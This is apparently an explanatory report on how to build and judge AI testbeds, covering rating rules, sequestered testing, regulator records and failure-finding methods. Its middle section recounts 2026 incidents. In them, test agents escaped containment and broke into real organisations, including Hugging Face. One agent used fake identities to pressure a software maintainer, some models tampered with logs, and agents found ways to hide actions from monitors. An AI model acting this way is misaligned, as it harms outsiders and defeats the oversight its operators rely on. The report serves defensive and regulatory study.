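| Actuator and plant realism | Do motors, materials and machinery respond as real ones do? |
| Hardware and software integration | Does the test include the production software and devices? |
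| Simulation-to-real transfer | Do measurements show that test results match results in use? |
| Attack and fault injection | Can testers introduce credible attacks and faults? |
| Scalability | Can testers afford enough runs for the claim? |
| Openness and auditability | Can a reviewer inspect the code, data and logs? |
| Governance records | Can a reviewer trace approvals, risks and decisions? |

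A rating of Strong requires documented measurements and records that a reviewer can examine. Moderate means the capability is documented and plausible, but some validation or records are missing. Weak covers partial evidence, and evidence from a stand-in that differs from the real setting in important ways. Absent means there is no evidence. Unclear means there is not enough public evidence, and it counts as Absent when someone wants to rely on the claim.

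The reviewer next picks out the dimensions that the claim needs, meaning those whose failure would be enough to invalidate the argument. If Rel(D) is the set of dimensions that claim D needs, and e(d) is the rating on dimension d, then the highest rating the claim can have is

L(D) = min e(d), taken over every d in Rel(D).

If a claim depends on three dimensions rated Strong, Strong and Weak, the claim is therefore rated Weak. Improving either of the Strong dimensions would not change that rating. If two dimensions are Weak, both have to improve before the claim's rating can rise. The rating limits what people may claim and does not estimate the probability that the system is safe.

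### What happens when the claim is narrowed

Singh and colleagues work through four cases using test platforms from the literature. They assume a particular set-up for each platform and rate it themselves, so the ratings illustrate the method and are not experimental results.

SWaT is a physical water-treatment testbed with real controllers and instruments. Suppose attack-detection software performs well there, and its developer claims that it will protect a different plant. Observability, containment and network realism are rated Strong, because researchers can contain the attacks and record their effects in detail. But the other plant may have different equipment and connections, and so different routes for an attacker. Attack injection and transfer to the new plant are therefore rated Weak, so the test results only weakly support the developer's claim.

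The developer could instead claim only that the detector behaved in a certain way on SWaT, under the recorded attacks. This claim doesn't need evidence about other plants, so the two Weak ratings no longer matter, and the claim can be rated Strong if the measurements and labels are good enough. The evidence hasn't changed, but the owner of the second plant now knows that it provides little information about that plant.

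The result is worse for tool-using agents. WebArena is a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox provides simulated tools whose state changes as the agent uses them. An agent may complete most of its tasks in both, with every step logged. If its developer claims that it is safe to use with people's real accounts, the developer needs evidence that permission controls would hold on those accounts. The tests provide none, so containment is Absent and so is support for the claim. The tests may also omit indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They can support the narrower claim that the agent completes these tasks with these simulated tools. This helps a developer compare two agents, but it gives a bank no reason to let either of them make payments.

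The robot case concerns a vision-language-action policy, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The policy succeeds in large-scale simulation and in matched comparisons with a real robot, and its developer claims that it can safely share a workspace with people. The matched comparisons support a Moderate rating for transfer on ordinary tasks. But nobody has validated the contact forces or the delay between camera input and movement, or tested whether a particular object could trigger hidden behaviour that an attacker planted in the model. These areas are rated Weak, and more simulations wouldn't raise the ratings. The evidence supports comparing policies on the tested tasks.

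The developer could also add a separate device that limits the arm's force whatever the policy does. The safety claim would then rest mainly on that device, and the evidence would have to show that it works, acts in time and doesn't share the policy's faulty sensors. This is the same approach as assuming that the AI will fail and analysing the protection around it.

In the fourth case, a driving system does well in the CARLA simulator, and its developer claims it is safe on city streets. The claim is Weak because nobody has measured the delays of the real hardware or compared the results with real driving.

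### Is a weakest-link rule too strict?

The rule has a sound basis in probability. A claim that requires both A and B to be true can't be more probable than the less probable of the two, and it is often less probable than either. If a claim rests on three independent assumptions, each 90% likely to hold, the chance that all three hold is about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Under the rule, this claim would be rated as highly as one that rests on a single 90% assumption, so in this respect the rule is too lenient. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that Strong ratings throughout don't prove that the evidence is sufficient.

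The rule can be too strict when different kinds of evidence support each other. Suppose a developer has a few real radiographs from another plant and many synthetic ones. Either set alone might be Weak evidence, but together they are more persuasive if the system does equally well on both. The reviewer can take this into account when rating the dimension, but the framework gives no formula for it.

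The result depends on which dimensions the reviewer considers necessary. Leaving one out can never lower a claim's rating and may raise it, so a developer has an incentive to keep the list short. Singh and colleagues forbid removing a dimension for having an inconvenient rating, but somebody has to enforce that rule, so the regulator should approve the list before testing starts.

The rule would also be far too strict if it had to be met before any real use. When Singh and colleagues rated families of test environments against typical deployment claims, none was rated Strong for sensing fidelity, realism of machinery or transfer to real use. Evidence of transfer comes partly from real use, so a regulator who demanded a Strong rating first might never get it. It makes more sense to use the rule to limit what a developer may claim, and to let a Weak claim justify at most a small, supervised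 step that could produce the missing evidence. The amount of evidence required for that step should depend on how much harm it could do.

### Keeping the test data from the developer

In *sequestered testing*, the evaluator keeps the test data secret and the developer submits the system. This prevents the developer from training the system on the test data, deliberately or by accident. It also lets the evaluator use data that the owner can't publish.

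The US standards agency NIST began such a programme in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes two ways for organisations to take part, both voluntary. Data providers contribute an unpublished dataset and a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models, which NIST tests in order of arrival. NIST publishes each eligible model's name and scores, with measures of uncertainty. It treats submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US category for sensitive material that isn't secret.

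The three initial tests, which NIST's *AITE Overview* describes, all give the model text and an image and require an answer in text:

- A test on controlling quantum dots, tiny structures that can trap single electrons, has 641 trials and uses mean squared error.
- A test on checking variants in the human genome has 10,000 trials and uses an average error rate.
- A test on recognising public safety events in images has 3,000 trials and uses a detection cost function.

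A detection cost function normally gives different weights to misses and false alarms. That would suit weld inspection better than an average error rate.

NIST launched the programme with results from only one model and hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks. For now, NIST warns in its *FAQs* against expecting similar performance on new data or tasks. The programme can measure performance on data the developer hasn't seen, but unlike a full supervisory testbed, it doesn't involve the staff who would use the system or test whether they could recover from its errors.

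Keeping the test data secret also has drawbacks. Developers who can't see the films their system got wrong will find it harder to learn why, and outsiders can't check the labels or repeat the test. Each score also reveals a little about the hidden data, so a developer who submits 20 slightly different versions and keeps the best has partly selected for luck. Singh and colleagues suggest limiting submissions and rotating the test data. An evaluator could also publish old test sets after replacing them, so others can look for mistakes.

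Nuclear inspection has long had a similar system. The European Network for Inspection and Qualification (ENIQ) has a widely adopted method for approving inspection procedures, equipment and staff. It combines a written technical justification with open or blind trials on test pieces. In a blind trial, the inspectors don't know what flaws the pieces contain. A qualification body reviews the evidence and issues the certificates. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) provides guidance specific to machine learning, and ENIQ (2026) added it to the recommended practices listed in its current methodology.

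The qualification bodies consulted for *Machine learning for NDT in the Finnish nuclear industry* thought ENIQ's framework was flexible enough for systems with a machine learning component. The paper also describes generating enough training data from a small number of flawed samples and mock-ups. If a developer makes training images from the same mock-ups used in a blind trial, the system may have already seen the test flaws in another form. The evaluator therefore has to withhold the physical test pieces as well as the test images.

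### Deciding what to measure

Secret data is of little use if the test measures the wrong thing. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), issued in August, addresses this problem by having each organisation build an assessment, the "TEVV-Athlon", around its own objectives. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The assessment uses Events and Tools to produce data on Blocks related to what the organisation wants to measure. NIST intends the framework to cover everything from simple statistical models to agents, and invited comments until 6 October.

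The consultant Marks (2026) names the four stages in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*: "articulate and organize", "define and construct", "apply and measure", and "synthesize and interrogate". For the weld system, the operator might begin with the objective of keeping defective welds out of service. It could then define missed actionable defects as the main measure, run a week of normal work with seeded films, and ask which welds and working conditions the results apply to.

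Marks welcomes the lack of a standard list of tests, because organisations can become good at completing a list without learning whether they assessed the right risk. He also reports the draft's warning about Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less useful once people treat it as a target. But flexibility suits an organisation assessing its own system better than it suits a regulator. Developers can choose objectives that their systems already meet, and nobody can compare the results of two developers who choose different objectives. A regulator using the framework should set the main objectives itself and let the developer propose how to measure them.

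### What a regulator needs

Even a technically excellent test rig may give a regulator little to rely on if it is the developer's own. Developers build rigs to improve their systems, so they reasonably discard uninteresting runs and change the software between tests. But a regulator has to be able to check a result without trusting the person who produced it.

This requires independent logs. The simplest arrangement is to send each record straight from the testbed to storage that the regulator controls and the developer can't edit. Both sides can also keep a hash of each file, a short code that changes if anyone later alters the contents. A hash can't show that the log was complete or accurate to begin with, so the regulator should also check a sample of entries against the films and the radiographers' own notes.

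The versions of both the model and the surrounding software must also stay the same throughout the trial. If an engineer lowers the threshold for flagging a film halfway through the trial, the second half tests a different system even though the model is the same. The developer should be able to make urgent fixes, but each fix should start a new version, and earlier results shouldn't automatically count towards it.

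Regulators also need the failed runs. A system that fails three of its ten runs looks perfect if the developer submits only the other seven, even though every record submitted may be authentic. To prevent this, the developer can number the runs before starting them and explain any that it stops or rejects. Some rejections will be legitimate, such as when a scanner loses power, but the regulator should be able to judge which ones are.

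The regulator needs the right to choose some of the tests, preferably at short notice. Otherwise the developer can prepare the system for the expected conditions, and some advanced models may recognise a familiar test. The regulator may choose badly, though, and spend the budget on conditions that never occur at the plant. Letting the developer object to a test in writing, but not veto it, would help.

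All of this can conflict with suppliers' wish to protect their models and data, which ONR found could leave operators without enough evidence. Inspecting files on the developer's premises may resolve some disputes. If a supplier still refuses, the reviewer should rate the missing evidence as Absent, even if the supplier has good reasons.

The weakest-link rule helps a regulator decide where to look first. Altering the records makes a claim look better only if it raises the claim's lowest rating. The records behind the lowest-rated dimensions therefore deserve the closest check, along with any dimension that the developer says is irrelevant.

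### A minimum specification for weld inspection

The suggested specification below is for the weld system described earlier, in which two models sort radiographs and a radiographer reviews some of them. The claim to be tested is that the two models together detect at least 90% of actionable defects at one plant, within a stated range of scanner and exposure settings.

| Part of the testbed | Minimum requirement |
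|---|---|
| Environment | A separate copy of the production software and review screens, with the plant's model of scanner and no connection to the live weld register |
| Films | Real radiographs of sound welds, mixed with radiographs of welds that contain deliberate flaws |
| Correct answers | For the flawed welds, a second inspection method, or cutting the weld open after the X-ray |
| Custody | An independent body keeps the films and test pieces, and the developer never trains on either |
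| Controls | Testers can change the exposure, scanner, defect type, share of defects and workload, and can attach a film to the wrong weld number |
| Records | For each film: both models' outputs, the thresholds and versions, what the radiographer saw and decided, and the time of each step |
| Repetition | Testers can restore the software to its starting state, and have a second set of films of similar difficulty for the radiographers |
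| Regulator's access | A live copy of the logs, a list of every run including abandoned ones, and the right to choose some batches without notice |

Before the trial, someone should break the system on purpose, for instance by swapping in an older model, to check that the testbed reveals the change. Borg proposed this kind of check for testing methods in general.

The flawed welds will probably be the largest expense. Showing 90% detection with 95% confidence requires the system to find every defect in a set of at least 29, because a system that detects exactly 90% would still find all 29 about 5% of the time. If it misses any, the set has to be larger. Testing two types of defect at two exposure settings, with separate welds for each combination, would take at least 116 flawed welds. Using 29 images of the same flaw can't replace 29 separate flaws, because a system that misses a flaw once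 will probably miss it again.

Even with all this, the claim would probably be rated no higher than Moderate. Flaws that welders make on purpose may be larger or neater than accidental ones, and the plant may have too few natural defects to compare them with. Until it has more, the developer could claim only that the system detects deliberate flaws of the tested types, at the tested settings. The operator could use that result to justify running the system alongside radiographers who still read every film, and could add each natural defect they find to the comparison.

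## Keeping a test from harming anyone outside it

A testbed built to provoke failure is a hazard, because its builders deliberately cause the behaviour they are worried about. If they make the glovebox arm push against a wall to test the barrier, the barrier may fail. With a machine like this, the danger extends only as far as the arm and the material it handles, so engineers can estimate the worst case before they start. The weld models can do even less damage during a test, because they only produce labels and have no connection to the live register.

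An agent that can use tools and networks has no such natural limit. It may be able to send messages, publish software and log in to other people's computers, so the worst case depends on everything it can reach. Testers also tend to remove protections, because they want to measure what the underlying model can do. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in one cybersecurity test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

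Developers also run these tests many times, so rare accidents become likely. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and initially found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems, or about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk, a pilot of 100 runs would have had only a 0.4% chance of revealing the problem.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal test of their ability to exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had intended the agents to work separately, on isolated virtual computers without internet access. But the environment contained flaws that nobody knew about, and agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

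The agents were mostly looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. The agents ended up running code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloading four private code repositories.

OpenAI's staff had several chances to intervene earlier. One team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and responders traced it to the test, but on-call staff advised that the run could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July, agents overloaded a supporting service they had taken over. Security staff rebuilt it, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company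 missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. That seems fair, although the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' messages.

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI began investigating on 19 July after an alert about its own systems. It found the connection to the attack on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day, and announced its involvement on 21 July.

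### Misconfigured tests at a contractor

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Irregular, a contractor, built the test environment. Anthropic thought the environment had no internet access, and told the models so in the prompt. But Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and the environment was connected to the internet.

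In one test, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so before it was taken down. A third model, used only for research, broke into a company's application but stopped when it found evidence that the target was real.

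Anthropic began its search on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to contact the three organisations. It reached two, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed, so the earliest break-in had gone undetected for about seven months. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress wrote to Anthropic, objecting that nothing in the company's account suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports this, since Anthropic began looking only after OpenAI's announcement.

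The same environment also affected other developers. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that an OpenAI model had attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) added that Irregular had reported related incidents involving other laboratories, but did not name those laboratories.

### Open internet access at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which agents attacked simulated networks. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and did not expect them to target real people. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer into approving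 the change. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the 10 runs, out of its total of 43, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other, out of 35. These rates are hard to compare because the runs were not independent. Some agents found and reused accounts and files that earlier agents had left online, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token left by another developer's model. A containment failure can therefore spoil the measurements as well as harm people outside the test.

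AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped every run within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and notified GitHub, which hosts the software project, before publishing its account on 4 August.

### Separating the two causes

In the tests at Irregular, the operators misunderstood the environment. Better checks and barriers would have prevented the break-ins. AISI intentionally gave its agents internet access, but the agents went beyond their task. Preventing that requires clearer limits, better model training, and monitors that can block an action. The Hugging Face incident had both causes, because the environment was less secure than OpenAI thought and the agents exploited its weaknesses without permission.

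Investigators can separate the causes by asking whether the harm would have happened if the environment had been as the operators believed, and whether it would have happened if the system had kept to its task. For the Irregular tests, the answer to the first question is no, but the second still needs an answer. Anthropic initially called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated.

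Anthropic later revised this view and said it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about the models' beliefs from what they wrote. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original record with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the targets were real did not meaningfully change its actions, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer instructions might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but they look like a weaker remedy for Mythos 5.

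Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. That improvement is not enough to rely on, and behaviour in a simulation may not match behaviour on the real internet. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that METR's November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from this investigation.

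### What the people running a test should do

The operator should check the environment before every run. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside testers to run cyber tests without internet access by default, and to first have the model look for weaknesses in the environment under close supervision. Testers should also confirm that each task has a permitted solution. AISI found that faulty prompts had made some of its tasks seem impossible to complete without going out of bounds, although agents also misbehaved in runs where the prompt was correct. Anthropic also recommends writing limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"). If a claim is false, the model has a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

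Someone must have the authority to stop the run. The alert on 27 June reached people at OpenAI who understood where it came from, but they let the test continue. The person with this authority should not be under pressure to deliver the results, and should have to approve any restart. Before approving one, they should know why the system misbehaved as well as which flaw it used. OpenAI closed the known routes before it resumed testing in July, but the agents found others.

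The operator should write *stop conditions* in advance. A stop condition is an observable event that ends the run, even if the people watching think it is probably harmless. For the weld system, this could be any attempt to write to the live register, or a loss of the monitoring feed. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind any of its most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This rule is useful because responders pause the activity when they are unsure.

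Even a strict rule cannot help until somebody notices a problem. The time for which outsiders are exposed is the sum

T = t(detect) + t(decide) + t(stop).

At AISI, detection took up to three days, while deciding and stopping took about an hour. OpenAI took 11 days to raise the decisive alert after agents regained internet access in July. Faster detection would therefore have helped much more than a faster off switch. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

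Some harm happens too fast for people to prevent. Mythos 5's malicious package was online for only about an hour, so a person who took 30 minutes to decide could have acted after some of the 15 systems had installed it. Anthropic now uses a classifier that blocks a suspicious action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. Stop conditions should depend on actions and network traffic as well as on the model's reasoning. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, they missed it because they relied on the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

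Synthetic data and identities limit the harm if the barriers fail. A test of a medical system can use invented patients, and a copy of an office network should contain passwords that work nowhere else. Fictional names need checking, because a made-up company may share its name with a real one. Internet standards reserve some domain names for testing, such as those ending in ".test", which nobody can register.

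As soon as an operator has good reason to suspect that a test has reached outsiders, it should notify them, even if the damage looks small. The outsiders may not know that anything has happened, and they may need to change passwords or check for stolen data. In September, OpenAI warned US federal agencies about agents that had acted beyond their instructions while gathering information from government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that the agents did not appear to have disclosed anything non-public. A contractor should also tell every other developer using the same environment, since those developers probably have the same problem.

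Finally, the operator must preserve the logs before cleaning up. Anthropic could find intrusions months later only because it had kept the records. The logs should be stored where the system cannot alter them, because OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their logs. Logs may also contain passwords or private data taken from the victims, so access should be limited.

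### Who is liable

The Record expected the Hugging Face case to raise questions about liability, but the 2026 incidents happened in the organisations' own tests and do not settle who would pay for damage if a regulator had approved the test. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act keeps participants in the Act's regulatory sandboxes liable under EU and national law for damage that their experiments cause to third parties. Participants who follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith avoid administrative fines under the Act, but the people they harmed can still make a claim.

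This is a sensible division, because outsiders never agreed to take part and should not lose their rights when a regulator signs a plan. The participants must still decide how to share the cost. If a contractor leaves a connection open and a developer's model causes harm through it, the contractor and the developer have both contributed. Their agreement should name one organisation to compensate outsiders first and recover the money from the others later. It should also record who requested each test condition, since a regulator may have insisted on the one that caused the harm. Whether the regulator would also be liable depends on national law.

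### What the laboratories paused, changed and resumed

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July. By the end of August it had resumed them, internally and with outside testers, under the new rules. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some closed for further review. AISI now requires testers to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

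OpenAI stopped the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in and isolated the model mainly responsible. It also paused some training of models intended for release and began requiring monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools. In September, a research model nevertheless used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, for 11 days.

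Before resuming training on 1 October, with internet access barred, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out. They succeeded, using misconfigurations and previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a much weaker claim than that no route exists. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had also found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100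 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### Whether such tests should run at all

Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) describes laboratories and security firms reconsidering how they test advanced models. The objection to these tests is that they put outsiders at risk without their consent, sometimes to study a configuration the public will never use. The usual reply, that the failures would otherwise appear first in real use, is only partly convincing for the 2026 incidents. Anthropic found that its public models' safeguards would have blocked the behaviour it reported in July, so ordinary customers would probably not have encountered it.

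But some people use these models without the usual safeguards. Anthropic gives certain partners access to Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and developers run unreleased models internally. Anthropic's pre-release checks had also given it no warning of misbehaviour this severe. Without the incidents, it might have learned about the problem only after it occurred on a partner's network. Banning tests would not have removed the danger at OpenAI either, because agents there first exchanged messages and gained forbidden internet access during training.

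Testers should provoke these failures without exposing outsiders to them. For example, they can use a sealed copy of selected websites to see whether an agent will attack a target that its instructions exclude. The copy will be less realistic than the internet, and an agent may behave differently if it notices. Testers can justify a live connection only when the sealed test cannot answer their question and they have already shown that a monitor can block out-of-scope actions before they take effect.

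## Causing failures and detecting loss of performance

A weld inspection system that misses one defect in ten can run for weeks in a well-built testbed without showing anything unusual, because most welds are sound and missed defects leave no visible sign. Testers therefore have to create conditions in which the system is likely to fail, and measure its performance closely enough to notice a decline.

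### Ways to provoke failure

The most direct method is *fault injection*, deliberately introducing a fault or disturbance to see how the system responds. Testers choose where the fault enters, when it starts, how long it lasts and how large it is, then run the same task with and without it from the same starting state. For the glovebox arm, a sensor fault might be a camera image that freezes for two seconds. A data fault might be a wrong entry in the arm's internal record of the box, and a software fault might be a lost message between the camera and the controller. Testers must also check that the fault reached the intended part. If the software discards a corrupted reading and reuses the last good one, the run tests the software's filter and not the model behind it.

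Invented faults may differ from the ones that occur in practice. *Bugs in Machine Learning-based Systems* (Morovati, Nikanjam and colleagues, 2022) warns that synthetic bugs can bias an evaluation by hiding the weaknesses of whatever is being evaluated. It collects 100 real bugs that developers had reported in machine learning programs, with the data and software versions needed to trigger each one. The researchers could reproduce only about 5% of the bugs they reviewed on the code-hosting site GitHub and 3% of those on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow. The collection leaves out errors in training data, so a weld testbed would need its own list of those, starting with borderline defects that experts labelled inconsistently. The developer's own fault reports are a good source, if the developer kept the files.

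Testers can also leave the system intact and change the conditions it runs under, for example by lowering the X-ray exposure in small steps until detection falls below the accepted level. The exposure at which this happens is one limit of the operating envelope.

In a *worst-case search*, a program picks a set of conditions, runs the system in them, measures how badly the system performs and uses the result to pick the next set.

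Two conditions together can also degrade performance more than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the weld models and their radiographer together miss 10% of defects normally, 13% when the exposure is too low and 14% when the workload doubles. A tester who changed one condition at a time would expect about 17% with both. The real figure might be 30%, because a hurried radiographer no longer catches the faint defects that the models miss at low exposure.

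A *factorial design* finds such interactions by testing combinations of settings. Five conditions, each with a normal and a disturbed setting, give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Testers can halve this number by coding the two settings as −1 and +1 and always setting the fifth condition to the product of the other four. They can still estimate the effect of each condition and each pair of conditions separately from the remaining 16 combinations, if interactions among three or more conditions are negligible. With 30 flawed welds in each combination, testers would run 480 inspections and use all of them in every estimate.

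| Method | Failures it tends to find | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fault injection | Bad responses to known faults, and safeguards that don't work | Faults nobody thought of, and wrong answers from a system with no fault |
| Shifted conditions | Limits of the operating envelope | Failures that need two changes at once |
| Worst-case search | Large losses under rare, specific conditions | Failures outside the permitted conditions, or in something the search doesn't measure |
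| Factorial design | Failures caused by combinations | Failures at settings between the chosen ones |

### When the comparison breaks first

A fall in performance is easier to interpret when compared with the performance of whatever the operator would otherwise use. The choice of comparison can decide the result, as Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) found in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration* when they tested three well-known controllers for cloud computing. All three use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error from rewards. DeepRM allocates computing resources to jobs, Decima schedules jobs made up of dependent stages, and Rossi, which the paper names after the controller's lead author, adds and removes computing capacity as demand changes.

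Khilji and colleagues expected realistic disturbances to hurt the learned controllers more than simple hand-written rules. They chose three disturbances: late measurements, workloads with more very large jobs, and small changes to the measurements calculated to mislead the learned controller. They made a prediction for each pairing of disturbance and controller, nine in all. They preregistered these predictions by writing down the comparison, the size of the disturbance and the statistical test before running anything, so they could not pick whichever analysis suited them afterwards.

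For each prediction they ran 30 pairs of tests, with the learned controller and the hand-written rule facing the same workload. Their measure was

Δ = cost under the hand-written rule − cost under the learned controller,

where "cost" is whatever the original developers had tried to reduce, such as delay. A positive Δ means the learned controller did better, and they had predicted negative values throughout.

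Seven of the nine predictions failed. The other two, both for Rossi, came true but proved little, because the hand-written rule was already ahead by 86 cost units without any disturbance. The disturbances widened its lead to 106 and 91.

Khilji and colleagues examined the results and concluded that they did not show that learned controllers are robust. With measurements ten seconds late, Rossi had beaten the simulator's crude built-in rule by 965 units, but stale measurements made that rule swing between the minimum and maximum number of copies. They replaced the rule with an equivalent of the standard controller in Kubernetes, the most widely used software for this job. This controller waits before removing capacity, and Rossi's advantage over it was only 23 units. The replacement beat Rossi in the other three conditions, including the undisturbed one.

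Much of DeepRM's advantage over the hand-written rule came from the way the testers injected the fault. Their method made each controller act on an old decision, and the hand-written rule did nothing when that decision no longer applied, which happened in 69% of the disturbed steps. Another reasonable way of handling old decisions cut DeepRM's advantage by 63%.

Decima's result was more robust. At the preregistered delay, Decima beat both the bundled rule and a stronger one, but at a quarter of that delay, the bundled rule did better in 24 of 30 runs. Testers who tried only "no delay" and "full delay" would have missed this reversal, which is a danger in factorial designs with two settings per condition.

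The misleading measurements changed DeepRM's preferred action in about 70% of the states checked, yet it still beat the rule overall. The overall result may be what matters for a cloud service. But one wrong movement of the glovebox arm can breach the wall, so testers of such a system should count wrong decisions as well as measuring average outcomes. Average cost also hid how often Rossi reconfigured the service in normal conditions, because its developers had given reconfiguration a weight of only 1% in the cost. Rossi reconfigured the service about 1,500 times per test window, against 56 for the crude rule.

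The study covers three systems in simulators that leave out much of what happens in a real data centre, so it can't establish whether learned controllers are any good. Its lessons for testbeds are better supported. A weld test should compare the AI with radiographers working at their normal pace with their normal equipment. If testers darken the films so much that a radiographer would ordinarily send them back, a better result from the AI doesn't show that it is robust.

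### Searching for failures that were avoidable

An automatic search needs a target, and "make the system do as badly as possible" is a poor one. A search for the lowest score on a network controller will tend to find a dead network, in which every controller fails. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, avoided this by searching for *regret*, the difference between what a controller achieved and what it could have achieved. If e is a sequence of network conditions and J is total reward, the regret is

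R(e) = J(best available method, e) − J(controller under test, e).

Their program, REGUARD, works in a loop:

1. A search program, itself trained by reinforcement learning, chooses the network conditions one step at a time, within limits that the operator considers realistic.
2. The controller under test runs under those conditions.
3. Several established hand-written methods run separately under exactly the same conditions, and REGUARD takes the best of their scores.
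4. The search program receives the regret as its reward, so it learns to find conditions that some ordinary method handles well and the controller handles badly.

Hè and colleagues tested REGUARD on three learned controllers. Sage decides how fast a computer should send data, Pensieve picks the quality of streamed video, and Park assigns jobs to servers. Sage scored 64% below the best ordinary method under the conditions REGUARD found, but less than 2% below it on normal traffic. The gap REGUARD found was 1.6 times as large as the one random testing found for Sage, and seven times as large for Pensieve. Park's loss is less certain, because the paper gives it as 43.5% in one place and 33.5% in another.

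The search also produced a failure that engineers could understand. When a stream of small jobs followed a burst of large ones, Park sent 97% of the small jobs to slow servers while fast ones stood idle. On normal workloads it sent only about 6% of jobs to the slow server it favoured in this case, so an average would hardly have revealed the problem.

The result comes with a mathematical guarantee, which is easy to over-read. If e* is the true worst case and ẽ is the one the search found, then

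R(ẽ) ≥ R(e*) − ε − δ.

Here ε is how far the search fell short of its best possible result, and δ is how far the best hand-written method fell short of the ideal one. Operators will seldom know either, since the ideal method is too hard to compute. A large regret is therefore solid evidence of a problem, but a small one could mean that the controller is good or that the search was poor. The size of the regret also depends on the reference method. One of those used for Pensieve is an "oracle", and if it knows the coming bandwidth, as the name suggests, no real controller could match it.

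A search for failures on weld radiographs could vary the exposure, the metal thickness and the shape of the flaw to find films that a competent radiographer reads correctly and the models don't. It would need thousands of trials, so most would have to use synthetic films. Testers could then commission real welds for the worst few cases, to check that the failure isn't a quirk of the synthetic images. They would still not know how often such welds occur, because a worst-case search estimates the harm from a failure but not its probability.

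### Sudden, gradual and intermittent loss

Performance can degrade in several ways, and each needs a different kind of monitoring. A new scanner can cause a sudden loss. An ageing X-ray tube causes a gradual one, which is harder to detect because results change little from week to week. Testers should compare results with the system's performance when the operator accepted it, because a baseline updated with recent results will fall as performance declines.

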